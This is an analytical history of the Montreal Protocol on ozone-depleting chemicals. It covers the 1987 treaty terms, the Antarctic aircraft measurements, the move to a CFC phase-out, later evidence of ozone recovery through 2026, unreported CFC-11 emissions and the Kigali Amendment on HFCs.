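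Reinstein said the purpose was to show countries such as South Korea that they could not profit from staying out. Substitutes cost more, so a manufacturer still using CFCs could undercut competitors in countries that had joined. The State Department was already worried about this. Tunisia's delegates had said in Montreal that their country planned to build a CFC plant to supply its region, and Washington asked US embassies to discourage such investments.

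GATT generally forbids discrimination between trading partners, but negotiators already expected its health exception to cover these restrictions. In February, several experts in UNEP's trade group had gone further, arguing that the treaty would not discriminate at all if it exempted non-parties that obeyed its limits. Article 4 includes that exemption for countries that submit data showing they comply, so a government could avoid the trade restrictions by meeting the limits, even if it never joined the treaty.

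### Exceptions for particular countries

Article 5 let a developing country delay every limit by ten years if it used less than 0.3 kilograms of the chemicals per person a year and stayed below that level. This was more generous than any option in the July draft. If the roughly 3.8 billion people in developing countries had each used 0.3 kilograms a year, the annual total would have been about 1.1 million tonnes, more than the world's CFC production in 1985. Growth on that scale was unlikely. UNEP's reviewers estimated in 1989 that, in 2000, CFC-12 for refrigerators in developing countries, including China and India, would come to less than 2 per cent of the 1986 world total, even if refrigerator production grew by 30 per cent a year.

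Richer countries also promised to "facilitate" access to substitutes and financial help, but the treaty named no sum, and the parties did not create a fund until 1990.

Another clause fits the Soviet Union without naming it. A country could add the output of unfinished plants to its 1986 baseline if it had begun or contracted for them before 16 September 1987 and had provided for them in law before that year. It had to finish the plants by the end of 1990, and its consumption could not exceed 0.5 kilograms per person. For about 280 million Soviet citizens, the limit was about 140,000 tonnes, more than twice the capacity for CFC-11 and CFC-12 that the Soviet expert had disclosed at Leesburg. Negotiators accepted the exception to bring in a large producer whose economic plan already included the plants.

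The EC's members could meet the consumption limits jointly, though each still had its own production limit. CFCs could therefore cross borders inside the common market without affecting compliance. Joint compliance was allowed only if the EC and all twelve members joined the protocol, which gave the EC a reason to bring in the reluctant ones. A smaller concession let countries that made less than 25,000 tonnes transfer production to one another or to larger producers. Sofaer and Negroponte gave the example of American factories supplying Canada if its small plants closed.

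### Reviews, votes and entry into force

Article 6 kept the regular reviews planned in the Chairman's text, starting in 1990, and widened the expert panels to cover technology and economics as well as atmospheric science. Parties would therefore learn at the same time whether the forecasts had changed and whether substitutes were available.

Parties could then tighten the limits on chemicals already in the treaty. If they could not reach consensus, two-thirds of those voting could decide, provided they accounted for at least half of the parties' total consumption of those chemicals. The decision bound all parties without ratification, including those that had voted against it, and normally took effect six months after official notice. This was a large concession for a sovereign state, though the consumption requirement kept many small users from outvoting the biggest ones.

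The voting rules made it easier to tighten the schedule than to cancel the halving, since cancelling it required the support of countries with two-thirds of consumption. Adding a new chemical was harder because, although two-thirds of parties could approve it, under the Vienna Convention's amendment procedure the change would bind only the parties that accepted it.

Parties had to report their production and trade every year, and could estimate their 1986 figures if they had no data. The 1987 text contained no penalties for countries that broke the rules. Article 8 only required the parties to devise a procedure for such cases at their first meeting.

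The treaty would enter into force on 1 January 1989 if at least 11 countries with two-thirds of world consumption had ratified it. This threshold addressed the American fear of accepting limits while competitors stayed free of them. It also gave the United States and the EC, the two largest consumers, a near-veto each, because if either stayed out, almost every other consumer would have had to join. European ratifications in December 1988 took the total past the threshold, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Europeans OK Pact to Limit Ozone-Destroying Chemicals*.

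### Chlorine would still have risen

The one-box model used earlier for CFC-12 shows what the 1987 schedule could achieve in the best case. This case assumes that every country obeys the schedule with no ten-year delay, emissions stay at the 1986 rate until July 1993, and each cut in production reduces emissions immediately. UNEP's 1989 data give CFC-12 a lifetime of 120 years and put 1986 emissions at about 22.9 parts per trillion.

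After the halving in 1998, the world would still emit about 11.5 parts a year. The air would by then hold about 588 parts, and natural processes would remove 588 ÷ 120, or 4.9, of them a year. The concentration would therefore keep rising, but more slowly, by 6.6 parts a year.

The next table shows the combined chlorine from CFC-11, CFC-12 and CFC-113, calculated with the same method. The total was about 1.5 parts per billion in 1985.

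| Emissions from 1986 | Chlorine in mid-1998 (parts per billion) | Mid-2050 | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen at the 1986 rate | 2.6 | 5.7 | 9.9 |
| 1987 schedule | 2.5 | 3.5 | 4.9 |
| 1987 schedule, then none after July 1998 | 2.5 | 1.3 | 0 |

Even with perfect compliance, chlorine from these gases would have more than doubled by 2050. It falls below the 1985 level by then only in the last row.

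The actual outlook was worse, because the treaty did not cover methyl chloroform, carbon tetrachloride or CFC-22. UNEP's reviewers assumed that methyl chloroform and CFC-22 would grow by 3 per cent a year and that every country would join. Under those assumptions, total chlorine would rise from about 3 parts per billion to about 8 by 2050. Models predicted that this would thin the ozone column by a further 4 to 12 per cent at high latitudes and by up to 4 per cent in the tropics, or somewhat less if they included the cooling effect of carbon dioxide. None of the models included the reactions on polar clouds.

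Governments could tell before the 1989 review that ozone would keep thinning. According to Time's *A Breath of Fresh Air*, Tolba estimated in 1987 that the world would lose at least another 2 per cent of its ozone over the next century even if the treaty met its goals.

The 1987 terms make more sense as a hedge. If the forecasts proved too high, countries would have given up some CFC uses they could mostly do without. UNEP's economists judged two years later that the first halving would cost little or nothing overall. If the forecasts proved too low, companies would already be working on substitutes, and parties could deepen the cuts without negotiating a new treaty. But the hedge depended on later decisions, because the 1987 schedule alone would have slowed the build-up without ending it.

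### Too weak, too early or unfair

Environmental groups and many scientists thought the treaty too weak. David Doniger of the NRDC called it "a half step" in the Los Angeles Times' *46 Nations Agree on Pact to Protect Ozone Layer*, and said the real reduction would be only 35 per cent. His figure comes from the extra allowance, which let rich countries produce up to 65 per cent of their 1986 output, though their own consumption still had to fall by half. The allowance was meant to let developing countries buy CFCs, so that they had less reason to build factories. But Doniger was right that world output could fall by much less than half, and it could fall by less than 35 per cent if developing countries expanded their own production.

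Rowland wanted a 95 per cent cut soon. He told the newspaper that ozone loss would worsen for 20 years even if all releases stopped at once. The build-up calculation supports him on the size of the cut. The best reply to him was that the treaty could change. Molina expected a stronger case for much deeper cuts in the near future. In September 1987 nobody could show that the EC, Japan and the Soviet Union would accept a 95 per cent cut.

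Industry made the opposite complaint. A DuPont spokeswoman said the treaty's cuts were unnecessary because there was "no imminent hazard to humans or the environment". The company had spent $15 million looking for alternatives and expected to need another five to seven years before producing them. Some companies that used CFCs also wanted weaker terms, according to Sofaer and Negroponte.

DuPont was right that scientists had not measured any harm to people. But a test of imminent harm suits a danger that ends when its source is removed, whereas CFCs would stay in the air for decades. The timetable also allowed for DuPont's own estimate, since the halving was almost 11 years away. The sceptics had a better argument about the size of the second cut, because governments had chosen it without knowing whether the substitutes would prove safe. The reviews and the option of voting to cancel the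 cut were meant to deal with that uncertainty.

The objection on behalf of India and China was that the treaty was unfair. The United States used roughly 1.25 kilograms of the chemicals per person, so after halving its consumption it could still use about 0.6. A developing country could never exceed 0.3, and from 2008, when its own delayed halving took effect, it would have to stay below 0.15. The United States, which had done far more to cause the problem, would then still be allowed about four times as much per person. Time magazine suggested that India might refuse to cooperate for fear of handicapping its development.

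Defenders could answer that the ten-year delay gave poorer countries time to skip CFCs and adopt their replacements. But that answer depended on the promise of help with the cost. China's chief environmental official seemed pleased with the terms, according to the State Department's cable, while India had sent only a silent observer to Montreal and Pakistan had taken no part in the talks. Two years later, McDonald found that many developing countries were still waiting for concrete offers of assistance before joining.

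## September 1987–1992: proof of the cause and the move to a phase-out

While delegates in Montreal settled the last terms of the treaty, two NASA aircraft were flying into the ozone hole from Punta Arenas, in southern Chile. The Airborne Antarctic Ozone Experiment involved more than 200 people and cost about $15 million (Tuck, 2017, *The Airborne Antarctic Ozone Experiment 30 years on*). The industry that made CFCs helped pay for the evidence against them through the Chemical Manufacturers Association, which shared the cost with government agencies, universities and European weather centres.

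### Two aircraft in the ozone hole

The ER-2, a civilian version of the U-2 spy plane, carried one pilot and 14 experiments to about 18.5 kilometres, inside the layer where ozone was disappearing. The DC-8 flew lower and used a laser to map ozone and cloud particles above it. The ER-2 made 12 flights and the DC-8 made 13 between 17 August and 29 September 1987. The ER-2 turned back at 67° south on its first flight because the air had reached −90°C, the temperature at which its fuel would start to freeze.

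James Anderson and William Brune of Harvard supplied the most important instrument, which measured chlorine monoxide inside the hole. Other instruments on the ER-2 measured ozone at the same time, so each flight produced paired readings as the plane crossed into the polar vortex.

NOAA's *Research Overview* compares two of these flights. On 23 August chlorine monoxide rose steeply south of 65° south, while ozone stayed almost level. On 16 September chlorine monoxide reached about 500 times its normal level, and ozone fell sharply at the same point on the flight path. *Ozone destruction by chlorine radicals within the Antarctic vortex* (Anderson, Brune and Proffitt, 1989) reports about 800 parts per trillion of chlorine monoxide at the start of the campaign, when only about 15 per cent of the ozone had gone.

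At the time of the August flight, air inside the vortex was rich in chlorine monoxide but still held most of its ozone. This made it very hard to argue that the high chlorine monoxide and low ozone measured there in September had unrelated causes, which the September readings alone could not have ruled out. Over the three weeks after the August flight, as sunlight returned, ozone fell within the region of high chlorine monoxide. At the ER-2's highest altitudes, it fell about as fast as the measured chlorine monoxide should have destroyed it, according to Hartmann and colleagues.

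The flights also produced evidence against the rival explanations. Nitrous oxide and other long-lived gases barely changed during September, so rising air could explain little of the loss. Instruments on the ER-2 measured 0.5 to 4 parts per billion of reactive nitrogen inside the affected region, compared with 8 to 12 outside it. These low levels again contradicted the solar theory.

Some puzzles remained. Chemists were still measuring several of the reaction rates, and at lower altitudes ozone was falling where the ER-2 had found little chlorine monoxide. On 5 September ozone over one area dropped sharply within 24 hours, too fast for any known chemistry. Air movements clearly affected the hole from day to day.

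### What the delegates knew

The ER-2 made its most famous flight on 16 September, the day governments signed the Protocol. The scientists released their first findings in a fact sheet that NOAA's *Publications* dates to 30 September. NASA's *Airborne antarctic ozone experiment (AAOE-87)* (1989) says they would normally have taken months or years to report on such a complex subject, but thought public concern justified a provisional account.

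Jim Margitan of NASA gave a cautious account on 1 October, telling reporters in New Zealand that both chemistry and weather patterns had caused the hole, and that it was "a lot more complex than we thought". The Press printed his remarks in *Ozone layer loss worst on record* (1987).

Some later accounts get this order wrong. Science (2019) reported that the findings helped clear the way for the Protocol's approval, and Tuck, the mission's project scientist, recalled an immediate impact on the Montreal meeting. The findings may well have helped with ratification, but delegates could not have read them before adopting the text. Murphy, who took part in the mission, gives a more plausible account in *A look back at AAOE*. He understood second-hand that Robert Watson and Daniel Albritton had passed on an assurance, based on preliminary data, that the results would not undermine the treaty. If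 he was right, the assurance removed a reason to hesitate but did not prove the cause.

Most specialists accepted the proof by May 1988, when they met in Snowmass, Colorado, to review the full results. Zurer (1988), in *Studies on Ozone Destruction Expand Beyond Antarctic*, reported that scientists who had blamed natural air movements a year earlier now accepted that chlorine was responsible. She added that, in retrospect, the 1986 expedition had collected all the key data. A government that insisted on proof would therefore have waited more than a year after the decisive measurements for the experts to agree on them.

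### Re-examining the global record

The aircraft measurements had explained the loss over Antarctica, but scientists still disagreed about whether ozone was also declining elsewhere. Satellite data suggested that the world was losing about 1 per cent of its ozone a year, far more than any model predicted. In October 1986 NASA and its partners, including WMO and UNEP, had set up a panel of more than 100 scientists, led by Watson, to find out whether this was true.

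The Ozone Trends Panel reanalysed nearly all the original measurements rather than only reviewing published papers. The satellite instruments used a small plate to reflect sunlight into them for comparison. The plate deteriorated in orbit, and nobody could determine how fast from the satellite data alone. Earlier analysts had assumed the wrong rate and greatly exaggerated the decline in ozone. The panel corrected the satellite record by matching it with ground readings taken at nearly the same time and place.

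The ground record also needed correcting, because some stations had maintained their Dobson instruments much better than others. The panel discarded data from some stations and adjusted data from others to account for past recalibrations and instrument replacements. It then allowed for the solar cycle and for a natural reversal of tropical winds that affects ozone roughly every two years.

The panel announced its results in March 1988. The table compares the losses the panel found with those that models calculated for 1969 to 1986.

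| Northern mid-latitudes, 1969–1986 | Measured loss, 30–64° north | Predicted loss, 30–60° north |
|---|---|---|
| Whole year | 1.7–3.0% | not given |
| Winter | 2.3–6.2% | 0.8–2.0% |
| Summer | not given | 0.5–1.0% |

Yearly averages had helped to hide the loss. If ozone falls by 6 per cent in four winter months and stays the same for the rest of the year, the yearly average falls by only 2 per cent.

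The evidence for a worldwide decline was weaker. The corrected satellite data showed an ozone loss of 2 to 3 per cent between 53° south and 53° north from 1978 to 1985, but the Sun was growing less active over those years. In models, the fall in solar activity alone produced a loss of 0.7 to 2 per cent, leaving between zero and about 2.3 per cent for other causes. The Dobson data could not show a trend for the tropics or for the southern hemisphere outside Antarctica.

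The panel was also more confident about the cause of the Antarctic loss than about the cause of the northern loss. It concluded that the weight of evidence "strongly indicates" that man-made chlorine was mainly responsible for the Antarctic loss. It said only that CFCs and other gases might explain all or part of the northern loss.

At Snowmass, Wayne Evans of Canada's weather service attacked the corrections to the Dobson data and suggested they could amount to "fudging". The Chemical Manufacturers Association obtained the raw data for its own analysis. Most scientists at the meeting thought the panel had followed sound practice, and another scientific meeting, in the Netherlands that October, confirmed the panel's findings, according to NJIT's *Additional Dates of Interest*.

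### From a half cut to a phase-out

In February 1988 three American senators asked DuPont to stop making CFCs. Its chairman, Richard Heckert, refused on 4 March, writing in a letter quoted in the campaign report *Du Pont* that "scientific evidence does not point to the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions". On 24 March, days after the panel announced its results, DuPont reversed its position and said it would end production.

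*There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) describes how this happened. DuPont's Mack McFarland was the only industry member of the panel. When the panel's findings became public, he and his colleague Joseph Steed told the head of the CFC division that production would have to stop almost entirely for the ozone layer to recover. Senior managers agreed in less than a week, but the company set no date and made the phase-out depend on finding substitutes.

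Governments took longer. In September 1988 Lee Thomas, the head of the EPA, called for a complete phase-out and cited the panel's findings, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988). The White House had still not adopted that goal in March 1989, when Thomas's successor, William Reilly, was urging it to do so.

EC environment ministers met on 2 March 1989 to discuss an 85 per cent cut in CFCs by the end of the century. They agreed instead to make that cut as soon as possible and to eliminate the CFCs covered by the Protocol by 2000. The Los Angeles Times' *W. Europeans to Ban Gases Destroying Ozone Layer* called the agreement a surprise. At the time, the EC produced 400,000 tonnes of CFCs a year, more than a third of the world total.

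Britain, which had been one of the most reluctant members, now supported the phase-out. A British official called the decision "a quantum leap forward", and Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher hosted a conference on the ozone layer in London the following week. In December a minister told the UK Parliament that Britain had taken a leading position on the timetable, but he did not explain the change. One likely reason is that British government scientists were reporting ozone losses of more than 95 per cent at some heights over Antarctica. Another is that ICI, the British producer, no longer expected to keep its CFC business. After DuPont's announcement, ICI's Mike Harris said it had been clear that "ultimately there won't be any fully halogenated CFCs around".

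The parties to the Protocol met in London in June 1990 and agreed to end CFC production and consumption by 2000. They also agreed to phase out halons and carbon tetrachloride by 2000 and methyl chloroform by 2005.

Developing countries would not accept this without help. They argued that they had not created the problem, since industrialised countries used more than 80 per cent of CFCs. Their own use was growing quickly, so the treaty could fail if they stayed out. The parties therefore created the Multilateral Fund, through which richer countries pay poorer ones' extra costs of complying, such as converting a refrigerator factory to another coolant. The fund began with $160 million for three years, with a further $80 million if China and India joined. Both had done so by 1992. However, richer countries refused to make their companies license the new technology, and the agreement was vague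 about how developing countries would get it.

The international assessment of 1991 found that ozone was declining year-round everywhere except over the tropics, according to WMO. DuPont responded by moving its CFC phase-out deadline up to 1996, and President George H. W. Bush later promised to end American production by the end of 1995. In October 1992 the Los Angeles Times (1992) reported that the ozone hole had grown to a record 9 million square miles and spread over inhabited parts of Tierra del Fuego. The parties met in Copenhagen the next month and moved the protocol's deadline for CFCs to 1996.

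The table gives the limits for industrialised countries. The last column shows the total CFC consumption each timetable would have allowed from 1993 to 2010, excluding special exemptions, measured in years of consumption at the 1986 rate.

| Agreement | Intermediate cuts in CFCs | Final cut and deadline | Consumption allowed, 1993–2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal, September 1987 | 20% from July 1993 | 50% from July 1998 | about 10.8 years' worth |
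| EC ministers, March 1989 (EC only) | 85% as soon as possible | 100% by 2000 | depends on the date of the 85% cut |
| London, June 1990 | 20% from 1993, 50% from 1995, 85% from 1997 | 100% from 2000 | about 3 years' worth |
| Copenhagen, November 1992 | 75% from 1994 | 100% from 1996 | 1.3 years' worth |

The London revisions made the larger difference. They removed nearly eight years' worth of consumption by 2010, and the Copenhagen revisions removed less than two years' worth more. The gap between the London terms and the 1987 terms would have kept growing after 2010, because the 1987 terms allowed half of 1986 consumption indefinitely.

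### Why the new evidence pointed to elimination

In 1987 a partial cut was a reasonable response to the forecasts. Albritton recalled that scientists told the negotiators that if the world froze CFC emissions while carbon dioxide and methane kept rising, the global average ozone loss over 75 years would be about 1 to 2 per cent. The loss could reach 7 per cent at 60° north, but a substantial cut would keep losses at high latitudes within the range of natural variation. Most of the scientists who advised the negotiators thought the Protocol matched these forecasts well.

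Peter Usher of UNEP explained at Snowmass that the ozone hole was already forming with about 3 parts per billion of chlorine in the atmosphere, and that the Protocol would let chlorine rise to 6 or 7. Repairing the hole meant returning chlorine to its level before CFCs, which required "almost a total ban". Once scientists had shown that chlorine caused the hole, a government that wanted to close it could no longer defend a treaty that let chlorine double.

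Predictions of ozone loss led governments to agree to a 50 per cent cut in CFCs, which they could review and even cancel. They committed to eliminating CFCs after scientists detected ozone loss and attributed it to these chemicals. The proof was still incomplete when the EC chose elimination in 1989, because scientists had firmly established the cause only over Antarctica, where almost nobody lives. Governments were acting on a probable explanation for the losses over Europe and North America.

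### Whether substitutes explain the second step

The main objection is that producers gave up CFCs because they had more profitable products to sell. Maxwell and Briscoe argue that DuPont had expected its future business to be in substitutes since 1986, and that its March 1988 decision to give up CFCs only sped up a change already under way. American CFC prices had not risen in real terms for more than a decade. The substitutes would sell for 5 to 10 times as much, and few companies had the skill to make them.

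This explains why producers did not fight a phase-out harder, but it does not explain the timing well. DuPont had the same commercial interest on 4 March, when Heckert refused to stop production, as on 24 March. No substitute became ready in those three weeks. Replacements for refrigeration were still at least five years away, and DuPont had recently found that one promising solvent was highly toxic to laboratory animals, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry*.

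The panel's report was the main thing that had changed, but DuPont may have had motives besides conscience for acting on it. Heckert later said the company acted as soon as it had hard evidence. Maxwell and Briscoe add that managers knew the findings would bring stricter regulation, and that one vice-president wanted DuPont to announce first and get the public credit. On their account, the evidence still caused the decision, by making regulation more likely.

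Producers also failed to get the substitutes market they wanted. DuPont planned to meet up to 40 per cent of future demand for CFCs with HCFCs, related chemicals that do less damage to ozone. Congress restricted HCFCs in 1990, and the Copenhagen meeting set a timetable for phasing them out worldwide. Congress also taxed part of the extra profit producers could make on increasingly scarce CFCs.

Substitutes explain more about the speed of the phase-out. In January 1990 DuPont testified that ending CFCs by July 1996 would cause "severe economic and social disruption", according to the Cry Wolf Project, which collects industry warnings about regulation. By October 1991 the company had accepted 1996 as the end date for its own production. The Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Accelerate CFC Phase-Out* (1991) gave the new ozone findings as the reason, but customers were also giving up CFCs faster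 than DuPont had expected. Electronics firms switched to water-based cleaning, or to circuit boards that needed no cleaning, without waiting for DuPont's replacement solvent. One firm's environmental manager said "the writing was on the wall" and the firm preferred to move at its own pace.

The 1987 treaty gave companies an early reason to look for alternatives to the chemicals it controlled. Without that start, governments in 1990 would have found it much harder to accept a 2000 deadline for the phase-out.

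## 1993–2026: whether the prediction and the treaty proved right

The phase-out made the early forecasts hard to check. Scientists had calculated how much ozone the world would lose if it went on releasing CFCs at a certain rate, but by 1996 industrialised countries had all but stopped making them. Even without a treaty, a check would have been slow. If the world started with air containing no CFC-12 and released the gas at a constant rate, and the gas lasted 111 years on average, its concentration would get only about a sixth of the way to its steady state in 20 years (1 − e^(−20/111)). Anyone who tested the 1974 forecast in 1994 would therefore have seen only a small part of the predicted loss.

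Scientists can still test some parts of the forecasts. They can check the chemistry, which doesn't depend on how much CFC the world released. They can also compare the forecasts with ozone measurements from the years before the cuts took effect, and they can now run better models with the emissions that earlier modellers assumed.

### Scoring the forecasts

| Forecast, 1974–1987 | What happened | Result |
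|---|---|---|
| Chlorine from CFCs destroys stratospheric ozone | Aircraft measured this over Antarctica in 1987 | Right |
| CFCs last for decades in the air | Later estimates of their lifetimes fell within the 1974 ranges | Right |
| Damage continues long after emissions stop | The ozone hole still forms 30 years after the 1996 deadline | Right |
| Losses are fairly even across the globe and greatest at about 40 km | The worst loss was over Antarctica, at about 12–24 km | Wrong |
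| The global column thins by about 1% a decade | A third of October ozone over Halley disappeared in about a decade; winter losses over northern mid-latitudes were about three times the modelled ones | Too low |
| Constant emissions eventually remove 3–16.5% of the column | Emissions did not stay constant | Untestable |

The forecasters correctly predicted the cause and direction of the change in ozone, but they were badly wrong about where it would happen and how fast. By the mid-1980s the threat had proved far worse than forecast, according to *Unfinished business after five decades of ozone-layer science and policy* (Solomon, Alcamo and Ravishankara, 2020).

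The industry had therefore been right in 1981 that the models were unreliable, but the reactions missing from them made the loss larger than forecast. It was partly luck that the error ran in that direction, because when chemists added chlorine nitrate to the models in the 1970s, the forecast loss fell. Forecasts can be too low, but one case is not enough to show that they usually are.

### The world avoided

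To estimate what controls prevented, researchers simulate a "world avoided", in which nobody limits ozone-depleting chemicals. The best-known simulation is in *What would have happened to the ozone layer* (Newman, Oman and colleagues, 2009). In it, production grows by 3 per cent a year from 1974, as if Molina and Rowland had never published their warning. The model is three-dimensional and lets ozone, temperature and winds affect one another, which matters because a large ozone loss cools the stratosphere and so changes the conditions that control further loss.

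In the simulation, the world lost 17 per cent of its ozone by 2020 and 67 per cent by 2065, compared with 1980. According to the preprint by Newman, Oman and colleagues (2008), the global average fell below 220 Dobson units, the usual threshold for an ozone hole, shortly before 2040. The Antarctic hole eventually lasted all year. In the tropical lower stratosphere, ozone declined slowly until the early 2050s and then almost vanished within six years, because the air had become cold enough for reactions like those in the ozone hole. By 2065, a fair-skinned person in a city such as Washington would have burned in about 5 minutes of midday summer sun instead of 15.

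In the international assessment of 1985, modellers had also tried 3 per cent growth in CFC emissions, and predicted a 10 per cent loss of ozone after 70 years. In the newer simulation, the loss reached about 30 per cent after 65 years. The two calculations started from different years and covered different chemicals, so errors in the older models account for only part of the gap.

In the newer simulation, global ozone fell roughly in proportion to chlorine, as the two-dimensional models of 1985 had predicted. There was no threshold beyond which the global loss sped up, as there would have been in the "chlorine catastrophe" that delegates argued about in 1984. The sudden tropical collapse came from cooling, which the 1985 models had not predicted.

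The 67 per cent figure depends heavily on the assumed growth of 3 per cent a year. CFC production had grown by 12 to 17 per cent a year before 1974, but the companies that reported figures made 21 per cent less in 1983 than in 1974. Growth of 3 per cent a year would have meant 30 per cent more. The simulation therefore leaves out the scientists' warning, the shoppers who gave up spray cans and the national bans, as well as the treaty, so it overstates what the Montreal Protocol achieved by itself.

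*Quantifying the ozone and ultraviolet benefits already achieved by the Montreal Protocol* (2015) comes closer to isolating the treaty's effect, because its 3 per cent growth in emissions begins after 1987. By the early 2010s the controls had prevented a loss of about 10 units, or 5 per cent, in the tropics, and larger losses elsewhere. The same model, run with the real emissions, matched measured ozone to within a few units over the middle latitudes and 10 units in the tropics. The tropical error is as large as the tropical benefit, but the benefit is the difference between the runs with and without the treaty, so an error common to both would mostly cancel.

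*Success of Montreal Protocol Demonstrated by Comparing High-Quality UV Measurements* compares ultraviolet readings taken at the ground with two sets of projections, one assuming the treaty and one assuming no treaty. The readings followed the projections that assumed the treaty.

Simulations like these can show what continued growth in emissions would have done to the atmosphere, but not how governments would have responded. Even without a treaty in 1987, governments would have had proof by 1988 that chlorine caused the ozone hole, and it is hard to believe that they would have let two-thirds of the ozone layer disappear. They would more likely have agreed on a treaty later, in which case the Protocol's benefit was the damage avoided by starting sooner. Nobody can reliably estimate how much later that treaty would have come.

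The physical results have weak points too. Newman and colleagues did not account for how the extra CFCs would warm the oceans, or how faster air circulation would shorten the CFCs' lifetimes. A second, simpler model gave a similar result, with about 20 units more ozone in 2040, but they had given it the same emissions, so the agreement supports the chemistry but not the assumed growth rate of emissions. *Environmental consequences of interacting effects of changes in stratospheric ozone, ultraviolet radiation*, from a UN panel, cites newer studies which found that unlimited emissions would have made southern Europe and Chile drier, and India and the Sahel wetter, by the end of the century. Each of those studies used a single model.

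### Evidence of recovery

According to WMO, the amount of ozone-depleting chemicals in the Antarctic stratosphere has fallen since about 2000, moving about a third of the way back to its level before the ozone hole. The hole has not shrunk as steadily.

The 2025 ozone hole averaged 18.7 million square kilometres between 7 September and 13 October, and broke up nearly three weeks earlier than was usual over the past decade, according to NASA and NOAA figures reported by IT-Online (2025). Its ozone deficit peaked at 36.7 million tonnes, compared with an average peak of 50.1 million in 1990–2010. Over the same dates in 2026, the hole averaged 25 million square kilometres, a third more. NOAA scientists attributed its size partly to unusually weak atmospheric waves in August and September, which left the polar vortex larger than normal. The hole was wide but not as deep as other large ones on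 record, according to NASA's *Ozone Hole Reaches Its 2026 Maximum* (2026).

Chlorine cannot explain the difference between the two years, because it changes by only a per cent or two a year. Paul Newman of the University of Maryland, who led the world-avoided study, estimated that the 2026 hole could have been about 3.5 million square kilometres larger with the chlorine levels of 2000. The 2025 and 2026 holes differed by more than 6 million square kilometres, nearly twice the estimated effect of 26 years of falling chlorine, so neither hole could show whether the treaty was working.

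Researchers get round this by looking for a fingerprint, a pattern of change that one cause would produce and others would not. Falling chlorine should raise ozone at particular heights and in particular months. September is more informative than October, because by October chlorine has already destroyed nearly all the ozone at some heights, so a little less chlorine makes little difference there. In 2025 Peidong Wang, Susan Solomon and others used climate models to calculate the expected pattern by month and height, and found it in satellite measurements since 2005. They also used the models to estimate how much ozone varies naturally, to judge whether chance might have produced the match.

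The timing of the hole is simpler evidence. Newman said in November 2026 that the hole had been forming later in the season in recent years, which he took as a sign of healing. The trend is uneven, because ozone loss in 2025 began relatively early, in late August.

Several large holes in the early 2020s led some researchers to question the recovery. *Potential drivers of the recent large Antarctic ozone holes* (2023) lists wildfire smoke, volcanic particles, the solar cycle, temperature and winds among the other influences on the hole. Greenhouse gases will affect the recovery too. The 2022 assessment's forecast that Antarctic ozone will recover by about 2066 therefore depends on assumptions, including full compliance with the treaty.

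### Unreported CFC-11

Countries had reported almost no CFC-11 production since 2006. In 2018 Stephen Montzka of NOAA and his colleagues announced that the concentration of the gas in the air had fallen only about half as fast since 2012 as in the previous decade. Natural processes remove roughly 2 per cent of it a year, so the slower decline suggested that somebody was releasing more. A change in air circulation could also have slowed the decline, but the gap in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had widened, which pointed to a new source in the north. Montzka's team estimated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or a quarter.

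Measurements from remote stations could show that CFC-11 emissions had risen, but not where. To find the source, scientists used stations in South Korea and Japan, downwind of China. Bursts of CFC-11 reached these stations when the wind blew from certain directions, and researchers traced the air's path with weather models. In 2019 Matthew Rigby of the University of Bristol and his colleagues reported that emissions from eastern China had risen by about 7,000 tonnes a year, which accounted for at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global increase. *Stratospheric ozone, UV radiation, and climate interactions* names the provinces of Shandong and Hebei as the main sources and new production as the likely cause.

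China's government then stepped up inspections, and by 2019 global emissions had returned to about their level before the rise. The extra gas released by then probably did very little harm to ozone. The larger concern is the CFC-11 still trapped in insulating foam, because it leaks out over decades. *Delay in recovery of the Antarctic ozone hole from unexpected CFC-11 emissions* considers a case in which factories had made about six times as much CFC-11 as the measured increase in emissions, and took another ten years to stop. The ozone hole would then recover about two years later than it otherwise would.

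The episode is good evidence that air measurements can expose cheating that national reports miss, but weaker evidence that the treaty's system will always work. Scientists took about six years to find the problem, and they could locate it because stations happened to be downwind. They never traced the rest of the increase with the same confidence.

### Emissions that the treaty allows

Legal emissions may now delay recovery more than illegal ones. The treaty exempts feedstocks, chemicals that factories convert into other products such as plastics. Governments had assumed that almost none would escape. A 2026 study led by Stefan Reimann projected that 3.6 per cent of production would escape over the rest of the century, up from an earlier estimate of 0.5 per cent, according to IIR's *Not restricted under the Montreal Protocol, feedstock emissions are delaying the recovery*. At current levels,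 these leaks would delay full recovery until about 2073, according to the University of Bristol's *Industrial chemicals delay recovery of the ozone layer*.

The treaty does not cover dichloromethane, a common solvent. Most of it breaks down before it reaches the stratosphere, but emissions rose quickly between 2011 and 2019, mainly in China. *Rapid increase in dichloromethane emissions from China inferred through atmospheric observations* cites a simulation in which continued growth of this kind would delay Antarctic ozone recovery by 17 to 30 years. The growth appeared to be slowing by 2019.

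| Source | Status under the treaty | Estimated delay in recovery | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreported CFC-11 | Banned | About 2 years | Most of it went into foam, and production ends over 10 years |
| Feedstock leaks | Exempt | About 7 years (range 6–11) | Emissions stay at current levels |
| Dichloromethane | Not controlled | About 5 years | Emissions stay at the 2019 level |

Researchers calculated these delays against different baselines, so they cannot simply be added together. None would reverse the recovery.

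### Substitutes that warm the climate

Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced CFCs in many refrigerators and air conditioners, are powerful greenhouse gases. If their use had kept growing, they would have warmed the world by 0.28 to 0.44°C by 2100. In October 2016 the parties adopted the Kigali Amendment, which requires richer countries to cut HFCs by 85 per cent by 2036 and most developing countries to cut them by 80 per cent by 2045. A few hot or fast-growing countries, including India, must cut them by 85 per cent by 2047. With these cuts, HFCs should add only about 0.04°C by 2100.

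The Ozone Secretariat gives a much larger benefit, up to 1°C, but its figure includes gains from more efficient cooling equipment as well as from the change of gas. The International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) cites the 2022 assessment's figure of 0.3 to 0.5°C for the amendment alone.

The treaty had helped create this problem by pushing companies towards HFCs. The switch was still better for the climate than keeping CFCs, which are also strong greenhouse gases. Newman and colleagues estimated that without controls, the extra CFCs would have warmed the surface by very roughly 0.25°C by 2010.

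In 2016 governments again acted mainly on projected growth, since most of the warming from HFCs was still decades away. They had a firmer basis than in 1987, because laboratories could measure how strongly each gas absorbs heat, and the main uncertainty was how many air conditioners and refrigerators people would buy.

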